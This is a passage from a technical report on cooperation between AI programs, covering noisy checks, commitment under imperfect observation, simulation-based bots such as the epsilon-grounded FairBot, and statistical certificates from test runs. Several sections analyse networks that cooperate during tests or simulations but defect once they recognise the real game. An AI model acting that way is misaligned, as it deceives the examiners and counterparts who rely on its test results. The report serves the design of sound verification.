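In this game a player always gains 1 by defecting and always loses 5 if the counterpart defects. A program that always defects, instead of only after a false alarm, gains an extra 1 − p. But it also raises the probability that the counterpart defects from p to q, so it loses 5(q − p). Under the condition, this loss is at least as large as the gain, so always defecting brings no advantage. If q equals p, the check carries no information and cannot support any cooperation.

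For an arbitrary Prisoner's Dilemma, the same calculation gives

(1 − p)²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + p²P ≥ (1 − q)T + qP.

Without false alarms, this reduces to q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is what the player loses if the counterpart notices and defects too. In the running example the gain is small relative to the loss, so catching 20 per cent of defectors is enough. If T were 9 instead of 6, the check would have to catch half of them.

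A model based on similarity also gives the figure of one fifth. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), each player gives some weight to the possibility that the counterpart will make the same choice. With these payoffs, cooperation is the only equilibrium when that weight is above one fifth.

Block and Levine's condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that ignore the signal and always defect are also in equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each, however good the check is.

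### Repeated play lowers the requirement

If the same two programs meet several times, a detected defector loses more than one round of cooperation. Block and Levine consider two rounds with no false alarms. After "same", the agreed program plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the counterpart's previous move. After "different", it defects twice. Two players who follow this program earn 10 each in total.

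A player who defects in both rounds earns 7 − 5q, which is less than 10 at any detection rate. A more tempting plan is to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, when no round is left for retaliation. This earns 5 + 6 = 11 against a counterpart that has not detected the plan, and 0 + 1 = 1 against one that has. The average is 11 − 10q, so a detection rate of 10 per cent is enough to deter it.

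For a game of N rounds, Block and Levine replace tit-for-tat with a harsher rule: cooperate until the counterpart defects, then defect in every later round. A player who departs from this rule again does best by waiting until the last round.

1. A player who keeps to the program earns 5N.
2. An undetected defector earns 5N + 1.
3. A detected defector earns N − 1, because it cooperates with a defector in the first round and gets 1 in each later round.
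4. Departing does not pay if 5N ≥ (1 − q)(5N + 1) + q(N − 1), which means q ≥ 1/(4N + 2).

The requirement is about 2.4 per cent for 10 rounds and 0.25 per cent for 100. The formula holds for two or more rounds. For a single round, the correct figure is one fifth rather than the one sixth the formula would give, because a player with only one round defects at once and never loses a first round by cooperating.

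False alarms limit this benefit. Block and Levine set p to zero in the repeated game, but their rules can also be applied with p at 1 per cent. The required detection rate for 100 rounds then rises from 0.25 per cent to about 2.2 per cent, and no number of further rounds brings it below about 2 per cent, roughly twice p. This is because a false alarm in either program ends cooperation for the whole series, whereas a player who departs from the agreed program can ignore its own alarms. A more forgiving rule might lower the required detection rate.

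Block and Levine's main theorem extends the idea to groups of players who see each other's moves only through noise. Without any check, such groups can often reach approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by departing. If a departure makes a warning signal more likely by some fixed amount, however small, the players can respond to the signal with a mild punishment whose expected harm to the departing player exceeds the gain. If they are patient enough, the approximate equilibrium becomes a strict one, in which any player who departs does worse.

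### When being wrong once is ruinous

The thresholds so far deter defection by ensuring that the counterpart's owner has nothing to gain by submitting a defector. But some counterparts will still defect for other reasons, such as a fault in training, a misjudged risk or malice. A player who accepts such a counterpart bears the loss, and the deterrence condition does not limit its size.

Suppose that a counterpart has passed the check and defects in the real game with probability e. Cooperating with it earns (1 − e)R + eS on average. The alternative, if nobody trusts anybody, is mutual defection, which earns P. Cooperating is at least as good only if

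e ≤ (R − P)/(R − S).

In the running example, the limit is 4/5, so a player could accept a counterpart that defects four times in five and still do no worse than under mutual defection. This is because cooperating with a defector earns only 1 point less than defecting against it.

The limit is much lower if S is a very large loss. In an example invented for this report, T, R and P stay at 6, 5 and 1 but S is −999, so a player who cooperates with a defector scores 1,000 points less than under mutual defection. The limit on e is then 4/1,004, or about 0.4 per cent. The deterrence condition without false alarms does not contain S, so it still requires a detection rate of only 20 per cent. A check that met only this condition would deter every owner who weighs the payoffs, but the other player could still lose heavily to owners who do not.

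How many defectors the check must catch depends on how common faulty counterparts are. Suppose that 1 in 100 counterparts always defects, and that the check catches 20 per cent of these and raises no false alarms. About 0.8 per cent of the counterparts that pass are then defectors, twice the limit of 0.4 per cent. To meet the limit, the check would have to catch about 60 per cent of defectors. If only 1 in 1,000 counterparts were faulty, the player's exposure would stay within the limit even if it accepted every counterpart without checking.

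Ruinous payoffs also make false alarms dangerous. An honest program that receives a false alarm defects, and if its counterpart is cooperating, the counterpart gets S. With S at −999, the general condition above fails whenever p exceeds 4/999, again about 0.4 per cent, even if the check detects every real departure. Above that rate, two honest programs would do better to defect from the start.

Repeating the game can relax the exposure limit. A program that stops cooperating after the first defection loses the 1,000 points only once, and it gains 4 points per round over mutual defection if its counterpart is honest. Over 100 rounds, the player could accept about a 29 per cent chance that the counterpart always defects. This assumes that the player can keep playing after the first loss, which is unlikely if the loss is ruinous.

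### Honest strangers and disguised defectors

Block and Levine's signal indicates whether the programs are the same, which is not quite what a player wants to know. *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (2016) illustrates the perfect version of this check with a short Windows script that compares two program files. Like Tennenholtz's programs, the script rejects an honest program that someone else wrote.

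A noisy check for whether two programs are the same can still prevent cooperation between programs that are written differently. Suppose that two players submit differently written programs, each of which cooperates after "same" and defects after "different". If each program receives "different" with probability q, each player earns 5 − 4q on average. They earn 4.2 each when q is 20 per cent but 1.04 each when it is 99 per cent, so a more accurate check makes both players worse off.

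A graded signal makes cooperation more tolerant of error. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program observes a single number, the difference between the two programs plus random noise, and cooperates if that number is at or below its own threshold. In the simplest example, the difference is the gap between the two thresholds, and the noise is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

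A player who lowers the threshold to 0.9 defects 20 per cent of the time. The counterpart observes a difference 0.1 larger than before and defects 10 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in the running example, the player gains 0.2 from defecting more often and loses 0.5 from the counterpart's response, which leaves it 0.3 worse off. Small differences lead to a little defection instead of a complete breakdown. The measure of difference still has to reflect whether the programs cooperate, since two programs with very different text can behave the same way in that respect.

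A test of behaviour avoids penalising unfamiliar code. Its false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a counterpart that keeps to the agreement, whoever wrote its code. But there are many ways to break an agreement, and a test will catch some more easily than others. Block and Levine's theorem therefore requires that every alternative code of conduct raise the probability of a warning. An owner who plans to defect will choose the violation that the test is least likely to detect, so q has to be the detection rate for that violation.

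A check's average detection rate can be misleading. A check that always catches nine kinds of departure but catches a tenth only 5 per cent of the time has an average detection rate of 90.5 per cent, far above the 20 per cent that deterrence requires. But an owner who knows about the tenth kind can choose it and face only a 5 per cent chance of being caught, which is too low to deter them.

Departures that gain less can also be deterred with a lower detection rate. Suppose a network follows the agreed program but defects in an extra 1 per cent of real games. It gains only about a hundredth of a point per game, so without false alarms a detection rate of 0.25 per cent is enough to deter it. The most dangerous departure is to always defect in the real game but appear to follow the program during the check.

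A statistical certificate with a failure probability δ of 1 per cent guarantees a detection rate of 99 per cent only for counterparts whose defection rate on the examiner's own inputs exceeds the certified bound. A network that cooperates on those inputs and defects in the real game passes as often as an honest one, so its detection rate is no higher than p, however large the sample. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always disguise their departures completely, the only pure-strategy outcomes left are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

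### Bagwell's result and the reply to it

An older result in game theory suggests that even a nearly perfect check could be worthless. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader can often gain by committing to an action that influences the response, but Bagwell found that this advantage disappears if the follower observes the action with even slight noise.

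Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. One can think of the example as two firms sharing a market. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more by holding back. The follower prefers to give way to a leader that expands and to stand firm against one that holds back. If they move at the same time, the leader holds back, the follower stands firm and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader expands, the follower gives way and the leader gets 5.

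Now suppose that the follower's observation is wrong 1 per cent of the time and that the follower is certain the leader will expand. If the follower observes that the leader held back, it dismisses the observation as an error and gives way anyway. But a leader who knows this can hold back and earn 6, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one without commitment, where each gets 4.

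Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding randomised choices. When the noise is small, the game always has another equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for a very similar game that also fit the payoffs above. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the formulas give the following results.

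1. The leader expands with probability 99 per cent and holds back with probability 1 per cent.
2. A follower who observes "held back" has two equally likely explanations, an error about a leader who expanded or a correct observation of one who held back. The follower is therefore indifferent between its two replies.
3. It gives way in about 49 per cent of these cases, which is exactly the rate at which the leader is indifferent too.
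4. A follower who observes "expanded" always gives way.

The leader earns about 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. The signal matters again because the leader is slightly unpredictable. Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists only if the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, or wrong at least that often, since the follower can then reverse it. The result also carries over to larger groups. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that for nearly all payoffs, players can still come close to at least one of the outcomes that perfect observation allows when the noise is small.

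Huck and Müller also studied the dispute in an experiment with students, using 20 pairs at each noise level and new partners in every round. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers who received the signal that the leader had committed gave the reply Bagwell's equilibrium prescribes in only 16 of 212 cases. Experienced players stayed close to the outcome van Damme and Hurkens favour, but inexperienced players did not when the noise was easy to notice.

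Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that Bagwell's result holds only if the follower has no doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Any real doubt makes the signal useful to the follower, so commitment can still benefit the leader. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, objects to the reasoning behind the result. If a signal had only 1 chance in 10,000 of appearing under the expected action, Kim finds it more sensible to conclude that the leader did something else. Kim's equilibrium concept lets the follower drop its expectation after such an unlikely signal, which restores the leader's advantage.

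A similar difficulty arises when the follower must pay to observe the leader's action, which matters for certificates because test runs take computing time. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small charge for observing the action makes the payoffs the same as if it were invisible, because a follower who already knows what to expect has no reason to pay. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows, however, that in contests where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal, a randomised equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

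### Deciding in advance how to treat the evidence

Block and Levine's result requires neither randomised choices nor doubts about the other player, because their players choose how to respond to the signal before it arrives and cannot revise that choice. Bagwell's follower decides how to respond after receiving the signal.

Without that restriction, the equilibrium would no longer hold. Both players submit the agreed program in equilibrium, so a player who thought about it would know that every "different" signal is a false alarm. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the signal was, so a player free to reconsider would defect after either signal.

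The check also covers how a program responds to the signal. A program that ignores warnings differs from the agreed one, and the counterpart detects the difference with probability q. If a player tires of false alarms and submits a program that always cooperates, the player earns 5 − 5q, which is less than the 5 − 4p from keeping to the agreement whenever the check is informative. In Bagwell's game, nobody inspects how the follower treats its observations, so the follower loses nothing by ignoring them.

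An AI system that receives a certificate about its counterpart could easily end up in the position of Bagwell's follower. If it judges each case afresh, it may conclude that nearly all counterparts are honest and that a failed check is probably a mistake. That may well be true, but an owner who expects this reasoning is deterred less. Suppose a check has no false alarms and catches 30 per cent of defectors, but the system acts on only half of the warnings. The effective detection rate is then 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent that the running example requires.

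The system therefore has to follow a fixed rule. It must defect after a failed check even if it believes the counterpart is honest, and cooperate after a successful one even though defecting would earn more. The counterpart also needs evidence that the system follows this rule. Nobody can read such a rule in a trained network's weights, so the examiner would have to test the network on both passed and failed certificates. The owner could instead put the rule into a few lines of ordinary code that read the result of the check and choose the move. The counterpart could then verify the rule by reading the code, provided the owner actually runs it.

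## Simulating the opponent instead of proving things about it

A rule for deciding whether to cooperate can be very short if it checks the counterpart by running it once. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses this idea to build a program that cooperates with copies of itself without proving anything. The method suits neural networks because it has to run the counterpart but not understand it. However, it requires a runnable copy of the counterpart, and it fails if the counterpart can tell a simulation from the real game.

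### The ε-grounded FairBot

A program that simply ran its counterpart and copied the result would never finish against its own copy. Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, avoids this with one extra line:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the counterpart against this program and copy its move.

If both players submit this bot, each new run has a probability ε of stopping at the first line. The probability that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost run cooperates and each run above it copies that move, so both real programs always cooperate, whatever the value of ε. The average number of nested simulations is the sum of (1 − ε)ⁿ over all n ≥ 1, which equals (1 − ε)/ε, or close to 1/ε when ε is small.

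The bot resembles tit-for-tat, with the innermost run as the first round. Oesterheld shows that any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the other player's last move can become a program this way, and that the program inherits properties of that strategy.

A program that always defects gets 6 if the bot stops at its first line and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 5ε. Cooperating with the bot earns 5, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 4/5. In general, the upper limit on ε is (R − P)/(T − P). Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and gets a limit of 2/3.

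Defecting only some of the time does not help the counterpart either. If the counterpart cooperates with probability x on every run, the bot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 5, so the counterpart scores 1 + 5ε + (4 − 5ε)x on average. For any ε below 4/5, this is highest when x is 1. When ε is small, the bot nearly matches the counterpart's defection rate without estimating it. With ε at 1 per cent, it defects in 9.9 per cent of games against a counterpart that defects in 10 per cent.

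Unlike DupocBot, the bot can lose to a defector. It earns 1 − ε on average against a program that always defects, which is a small loss with these payoffs. If S were −999, the average would be 1 − 1,000ε, or −9 when ε is 1 per cent.

A very small ε makes cooperation less likely if the programs make mistakes, as trained networks would if they had to carry out the rule themselves. Suppose 1 per cent of runs at every level end in defection by accident. The runs above copy that defection up the chain. The probability c that a run ends in cooperation then satisfies c = 0.99 × (ε + (1 − ε)c), which gives the last column of the table.

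| ε | Average number of nested runs | Payoff of a program that always defects | Bot's payoff against it | How often a bot cooperates with its copy if 1% of runs go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 91% |
| 50% | 1 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 99% |

So ε should be well above the rate of accidents. That is easy in the running example, but when cooperating with a defector is ruinous, the same increase in ε lowers the expected payoff much more.

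### Running a program without understanding it

Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation treats two programs the same if they behave the same. The players therefore do not have to agree on a program text, or even on ε. Duclaux and colleagues see simulation and proof as closely related, since a successful run proves what the program does. But if the program makes random choices, a run is only one sample of its behaviour.

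The bot also cooperates with programs that search for proofs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows this for FairBot, ignoring limits on proof length. E stands for "the ε-grounded bot cooperates" and F for "FairBot cooperates".

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of E, so □E → F.
2. The ε-grounded bot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so F → E.
3. Together these give □E → E, and by Löb's theorem E is provable.
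4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded bot therefore cooperates too.

Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates". When the counterpart is the ε-grounded bot, that statement follows from the bot's code, as in line 2, so the two cooperate and the proof doesn't use Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot requires proof that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects, but the ε-grounded bot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires proof only that the counterpart would defect against that program with probability at least θ. This version and the ε-grounded bot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects.

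If a trained network merely behaved like the ε-grounded bot, a proof-based program would probably find no proof that the network cooperates, so it would defect. But another ε-grounded bot would cooperate with the network.

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded bot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it misses the chance to earn 6 by defecting against them. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld doubts that this is a serious fault, because a program that always cooperates may be part of a test. A player could randomise between two programs, one that always cooperates and one that runs the opponent against the first and cooperates only if the opponent did. An opponent that exploits the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second.

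### Shared randomness and games with more players

The bot runs its counterpart at most once per call, and running it more often can keep the process from ever ending. If every program started two simulations with probability 1 − ε, each run would lead to almost two more on average, and the simulations would usually multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below one half, the process ends with a probability of at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. So two programs that test each other cannot each begin by running the other 1,000 times. The same problem arises in three-player games, where a program may need to know what both of the others do.

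Cooper and colleagues coordinate when the simulations stop. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it runs the programs on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every branch then stops at the same number, the first one below ε. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and the expected running time is finite only if the programs store and reuse results.

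With a shared list, such programs can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-recognising programs can, without their sensitivity to the exact text.

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program simulates the others using its own, so its simulation results are independent of the other programs' results and of what happens in the real game. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

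Suppose one pirate uses a private random number to defect with probability 3/4, and the number stays the same throughout each simulation another pirate runs. Each of the others then detects the defection at most three quarters of the time. If they respond by hiring lawyers, they both do so in only 9/16 of games, and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate still earns about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how the programs halt, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness.

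The running example avoids this problem because each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on their own move and one that depends only on the other player's. Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough for such games.

If only one side simulates, it can run the other's program several times. In another of their examples, an investor has $3 and can keep it or send it to a trustee, which doubles it. The trustee then either returns $4 and keeps $2, which is fair, or keeps all $6, which is greedy. The investor runs the trustee's program before deciding. If the investor sends the money after one fair run, a trustee that is greedy a quarter of the time earns $2.25 on average, more than the $2 it would earn by always being fair. If the investor sends the money only after two fair runs in a row, the same trustee earns about $1.69 on average, and no rate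 of greed earns it more than $2. Because the trustee's program never runs the investor's, the investor could also run it thousands of times and estimate its rate of greed closely.

### Agents that may be in a simulation

The programs described so far follow fixed code. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether simulation also helps agents that reason about their own situation. In their model, a device simulates both agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the real agents the result before they choose.

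A single simulation does not produce cooperation. Agents who see its result know they are real, so their choice can no longer influence anyone, and they defect. The simulated agents have no reason to cooperate either, since the real ones will defect anyway.

The model therefore gives the simulated agents the same device, which refuses to run a further simulation with a probability of, say, 1 per cent. An agent that has watched a series of simulations does not know whether it is real or part of a simulation that another pair of agents is watching. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. With a refusal rate of 1 per cent, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of being real. By defecting, it gains 1 point if it is real and loses 4 if it is simulated, because the defection then spreads up to the real game. In the running example, cooperation is stable as long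 as the refusal rate is at most 80 per cent, the same limit as for ε.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. If the number of simulations has a fixed maximum, for example because everyone knows the computing budget, it is equivalent to a finitely repeated game. Agents who see the maximum number of simulations know they are real and defect. Those one level below foresee this and defect too, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the same reasoning rules out cooperation at every level.

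### When running the counterpart costs money

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other. In its example, Alice can entrust her savings of $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble earn $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice can pay $7,000 to find out in advance what the system will do.

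Alice does not always pay in equilibrium, because a check on a system that always cooperates would be a waste of money. The equilibrium with simulation follows from two conditions:

1. Bobble must be indifferent between an honest system, which earns $25,000, and a dishonest one, which earns $150,000 if Alice does not check. This requires that Alice trust it blindly one time in six and simulate it the other five.
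2. Alice must be indifferent between paying $7,000 and risking $100,000. This requires that Bobble defect 7 per cent of the time.

Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time. If the price rose above $20,000, simulating would no longer be worthwhile for her. There is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking.

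The 7 per cent arises because Alice decides each time whether to check. If she could commit to checking often enough, as a published program does, Bobble would have no reason to defect.

### Three ways out of the circle

Two networks that test each other can both fail, however many runs they use. Suppose each network cooperates only with counterparts that have passed its test. When the first network tests the second, the first has not yet passed the second's test, so the second defects, as its rule requires, and fails. The same happens when the second tests the first. Both tests accurately measure what the networks do at that moment, but the networks reject each other even though both are willing to cooperate.

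One solution is to add a random base case, as the ε-grounded FairBot does. It cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. This requires no agreement between the players, but defectors can exploit the bot with probability ε, and the bot has to run nested simulations.

The players can also test a conditional property, "cooperates if the counterpart holds a valid certificate". The examiner gives the network a specimen certificate about its counterpart and records whether the network cooperates. This works before any real certificate exists, so the two sides can test each other separately and then exchange results. CIMCIC similarly proves an "if" statement about its counterpart instead of an outcome.

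To avoid a circular definition, a certificate should state only that a program passed a particular test procedure. The procedure can then use specimen certificates without assuming that any program has earned a real one. The examiner can run any number of tests, because no test triggers another. But the specimens must look exactly like real certificates, or a network could cooperate when shown a specimen and defect when shown a real certificate. The examiner must also keep the specimens from leaking, since a program that obtained one could pass it off as real.

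The third solution is for one side to commit first. Oesterheld points out in the interview with Filan that the simple program without the ε line works if its owner publishes it before the other player chooses. The other player can see that it copies whatever its counterpart does, and submit a program that always cooperates. The programs don't loop forever, because only one simulates the other. The second player earns 5 this way, compared with 1 for defecting. But a program that always cooperates has no protection if the first player secretly runs different code.

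### Computing cost, access and recognition

With ε at 1 per cent, each real bot needs 99 nested runs on average, and more than 450 in about 1 game in 100. That is trivial for short programs but not when every run is a long negotiation by a large model. Oesterheld mentions that when two ε-grounded bots play each other, a clever compiler could work out the result without running anything, since every level copies cooperation from the level below. This would rarely work with a trained network, so a larger ε is the simpler remedy where the payoffs allow it.

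Simulation also requires a working copy of the other agent. Companies guard their model weights, and the copy may contain other secrets. In their work on costly simulation, Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners, one of whom protects their joint profit with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the partnership would never form, and both would be worse off.

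An owner could instead let the other party query the model without releasing its weights, but the owner then sees every query and controls every answer. For joint simulation, Kovarik and colleagues propose a trusted third party that receives both programs, runs the nested simulations and carries out the final moves. This keeps each player's code hidden from the other and ensures that the program tested is the one that acts. They suggest that cryptography might one day let the players run the simulation jointly without a third party.

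The most serious limitation is that the counterpart may behave differently when it recognises a simulation, and language models sometimes recognise tests. Suppose a counterpart of the ε-grounded bot looks for signs that the game is real and defects when it finds one. Let r be the probability that it finds one in the real game, and m the probability that it mistakenly finds one in a simulation. Compared with always cooperating, it gains 1 point with probability r. It loses 5 points with probability (1 − ε)m, when the bot sees it defect in the simulation and copies the move.

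For small ε, the strategy therefore benefits the network if the sign is more than about five times as common in the real game as in simulations. A network can meet this condition even if it can rarely distinguish the real game from a simulation. If the sign never appears in simulations, defecting when it appears always benefits the network, and the bot gets 0 each time.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that perfect simulations of AI agents are possible in principle, because an agent receives its whole environment as a stream of bits that a simulator could reproduce. They also describe a case where this should work in practice, in which Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. Alice and Bob give a third party two programs, which receive only the results of earlier simulations and return a donation amount of up to $100,000. Barring security flaws, neither program can detect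 whether it is being simulated.

If the programs instead had to donate from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply the more an agent interacts with the world. For any given task, they suggest asking whether any agent is both advanced enough to do it and simple enough to be simulated without noticing.

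## What a sample of a network's behaviour can guarantee

When testing one network does not trigger a test of the other, an examiner can run thousands of tests. If the network cooperates in all of about 3,000 tests, the examiner can certify, at 95 per cent confidence, that it defects on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs of the kind tested. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the network, so sampling remains practical even when proof is not. A rival relying on the result also needs to know who chose the inputs, how many networks failed before this one passed, and whether the tested network is the one that will act.

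### From test runs to a certificate

Both sides have to fix the distribution of test inputs, the network, including its settings and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), and a rule for what counts as a defection. The highest allowed defection rate and the failure probability δ then determine n, the number of independent tests. In the simplest version, the examiner issues the certificate only if no test ends in a defection.

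Computer scientists call a guarantee of this kind "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the defection rate that the certificate allows, and "probably" to the chance δ that the sample was misleading. Lowering either takes more random tests, and no number of them brings either to zero.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines the guarantee for cases where an untrusted party supplies the model. It requires completeness, meaning that an honest supplier nearly always passes, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest supplier almost never gets a bad model accepted, whatever it tries. For a conditional cooperator, completeness means a low false alarm rate p and soundness means a high detection rate q.

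### How many clean tests are enough

A network with defection rate e cooperates on one random input with probability 1 − e, and on n independent inputs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The examiner wants this probability to be at most δ for every network whose rate exceeds the certified one. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for e gives the rate that n clean tests can certify:

e ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small rates, this is close to ln(1/δ)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. With δ at 5 per cent, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the certified rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) derives the same number of tests for audits of AI models.

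| Highest defection rate allowed | Clean tests needed, δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.4% | 748 | 1,149 | 1,724 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

The first row is the exposure limit in the running example, and the fourth is roughly the limit when trusting a defector loses 1,000 points. Halving the allowed rate doubles the number of tests, but raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent (cutting δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent) multiplies it by only 2.3.

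A network that defects at just above the allowed rate passes with probability δ, and networks that defect more often are less likely to pass. With 748 tests, a network that defects on 0.4 per cent of inputs passes 5 per cent of the time, one that defects on 1 per cent passes about once in 1,800 attempts, and one that always defects never passes. So δ is the chance that the first of these networks passes the tests, not the chance that it defects in a real game, which is only 0.4 per cent.

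### When some tests fail

An examiner who rejects a network after a single defection can reject honest networks that make occasional mistakes. A network that defects by accident on 0.05 per cent of inputs, well within the 0.4 per cent limit, fails at least one of 748 tests about 31 per cent of the time. With ruinous payoffs, a false alarm rate above 0.4 per cent is enough to destroy cooperation, so the examiner has to tolerate a few defections.

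The exact binomial interval gives the certified rate in that case. If k of the n tests end in defection, the upper limit is the rate e at which a network would produce k or fewer defections with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ = δ. For 3,000 tests at 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.10 per cent with no defections, 0.16 per cent with one, 0.21 per cent with two and 0.35 per cent with five.

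The examiner can keep both kinds of error low by allowing some failures and running more tests. Suppose the examiner runs 2,630 tests, three and a half times as many as before, and accepts up to five defections. A network with a defection rate of 0.4 per cent still passes only about 5 per cent of the time, but the honest network with a rate of 0.05 per cent now fails only about 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 31 per cent.

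Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues warn in *PyDSMC*, a software tool for testing neural agents, against the more common interval based on the normal distribution. That interval reaches its stated confidence only on average over the possible rates. Its width depends on how much the results vary, so after ten tests without a defection it has no width and puts the defection rate at exactly zero. They also describe a popular method that keeps testing until the interval is narrow enough, but whose true confidence can be much lower than stated. An examiner who uses the exact interval should therefore fix the number of tests in advance, rather than add more after a disappointing result.

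### A clean record followed by a defection

A player about to make one decision may care less about the counterpart's defection rate than about the chance of being deceived, meaning the chance that the counterpart will cooperate in all n tests and then defect. This chance has an upper bound that holds however common bad counterparts are.

Suppose that the n tests and the real decision are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 decisions is equally likely. A network that cooperates in every test and then defects in the real decision has defected exactly once, in the last position. If there is exactly one defection, it is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. The probability of being deceived in this way is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

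The two sides could make their decisions exchangeable by design. They write 1,000 prompts, freeze the network, and draw one prompt at random for the real game. The network first answers the other 999 as tests. If its owner built it to defect on just one of the prompts, the chance that it passes every test and then defects in the real game is 1 in 1,000. The network must keep no memory between prompts, or it could count the tests, and nothing else may reveal which prompt is real.

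If the inputs are independent draws and the network defects at a fixed rate e, the limit is tighter still. The probability of being deceived after n tests is then e(1 − e)ⁿ, which peaks at about 0.37/(n + 1) when e is 1/(n + 1).

None of these figures is the probability that a counterpart that has passed will defect. Suppose that every applicant defects half the time and that the examiner runs ten tests. Only 1 applicant in 1,024 passes, and those that pass still defect half the time. The chance that a given applicant passes and then defects is therefore 1 in 2,048, far below the limit of 1 in 11.

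Dividing the limit by the share of counterparts that pass gives a limit on the chance of defection after a pass. In the ruinous example, a player can tolerate defection in at most 1 of 251 games with accepted counterparts. The player can guarantee this with 250 clean tests if nearly all counterparts pass, 501 if half pass, and about 25,000 if 1 per cent pass. An examiner who tests many counterparts can measure the share that pass, but a player who faces a single counterpart of unknown origin has to assume something about how common bad ones are. For example, a player who initially considers every defection rate equally likely should put the chance of defection after n clean tests at 1/(n + 2).

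### Inputs, random choices and other models

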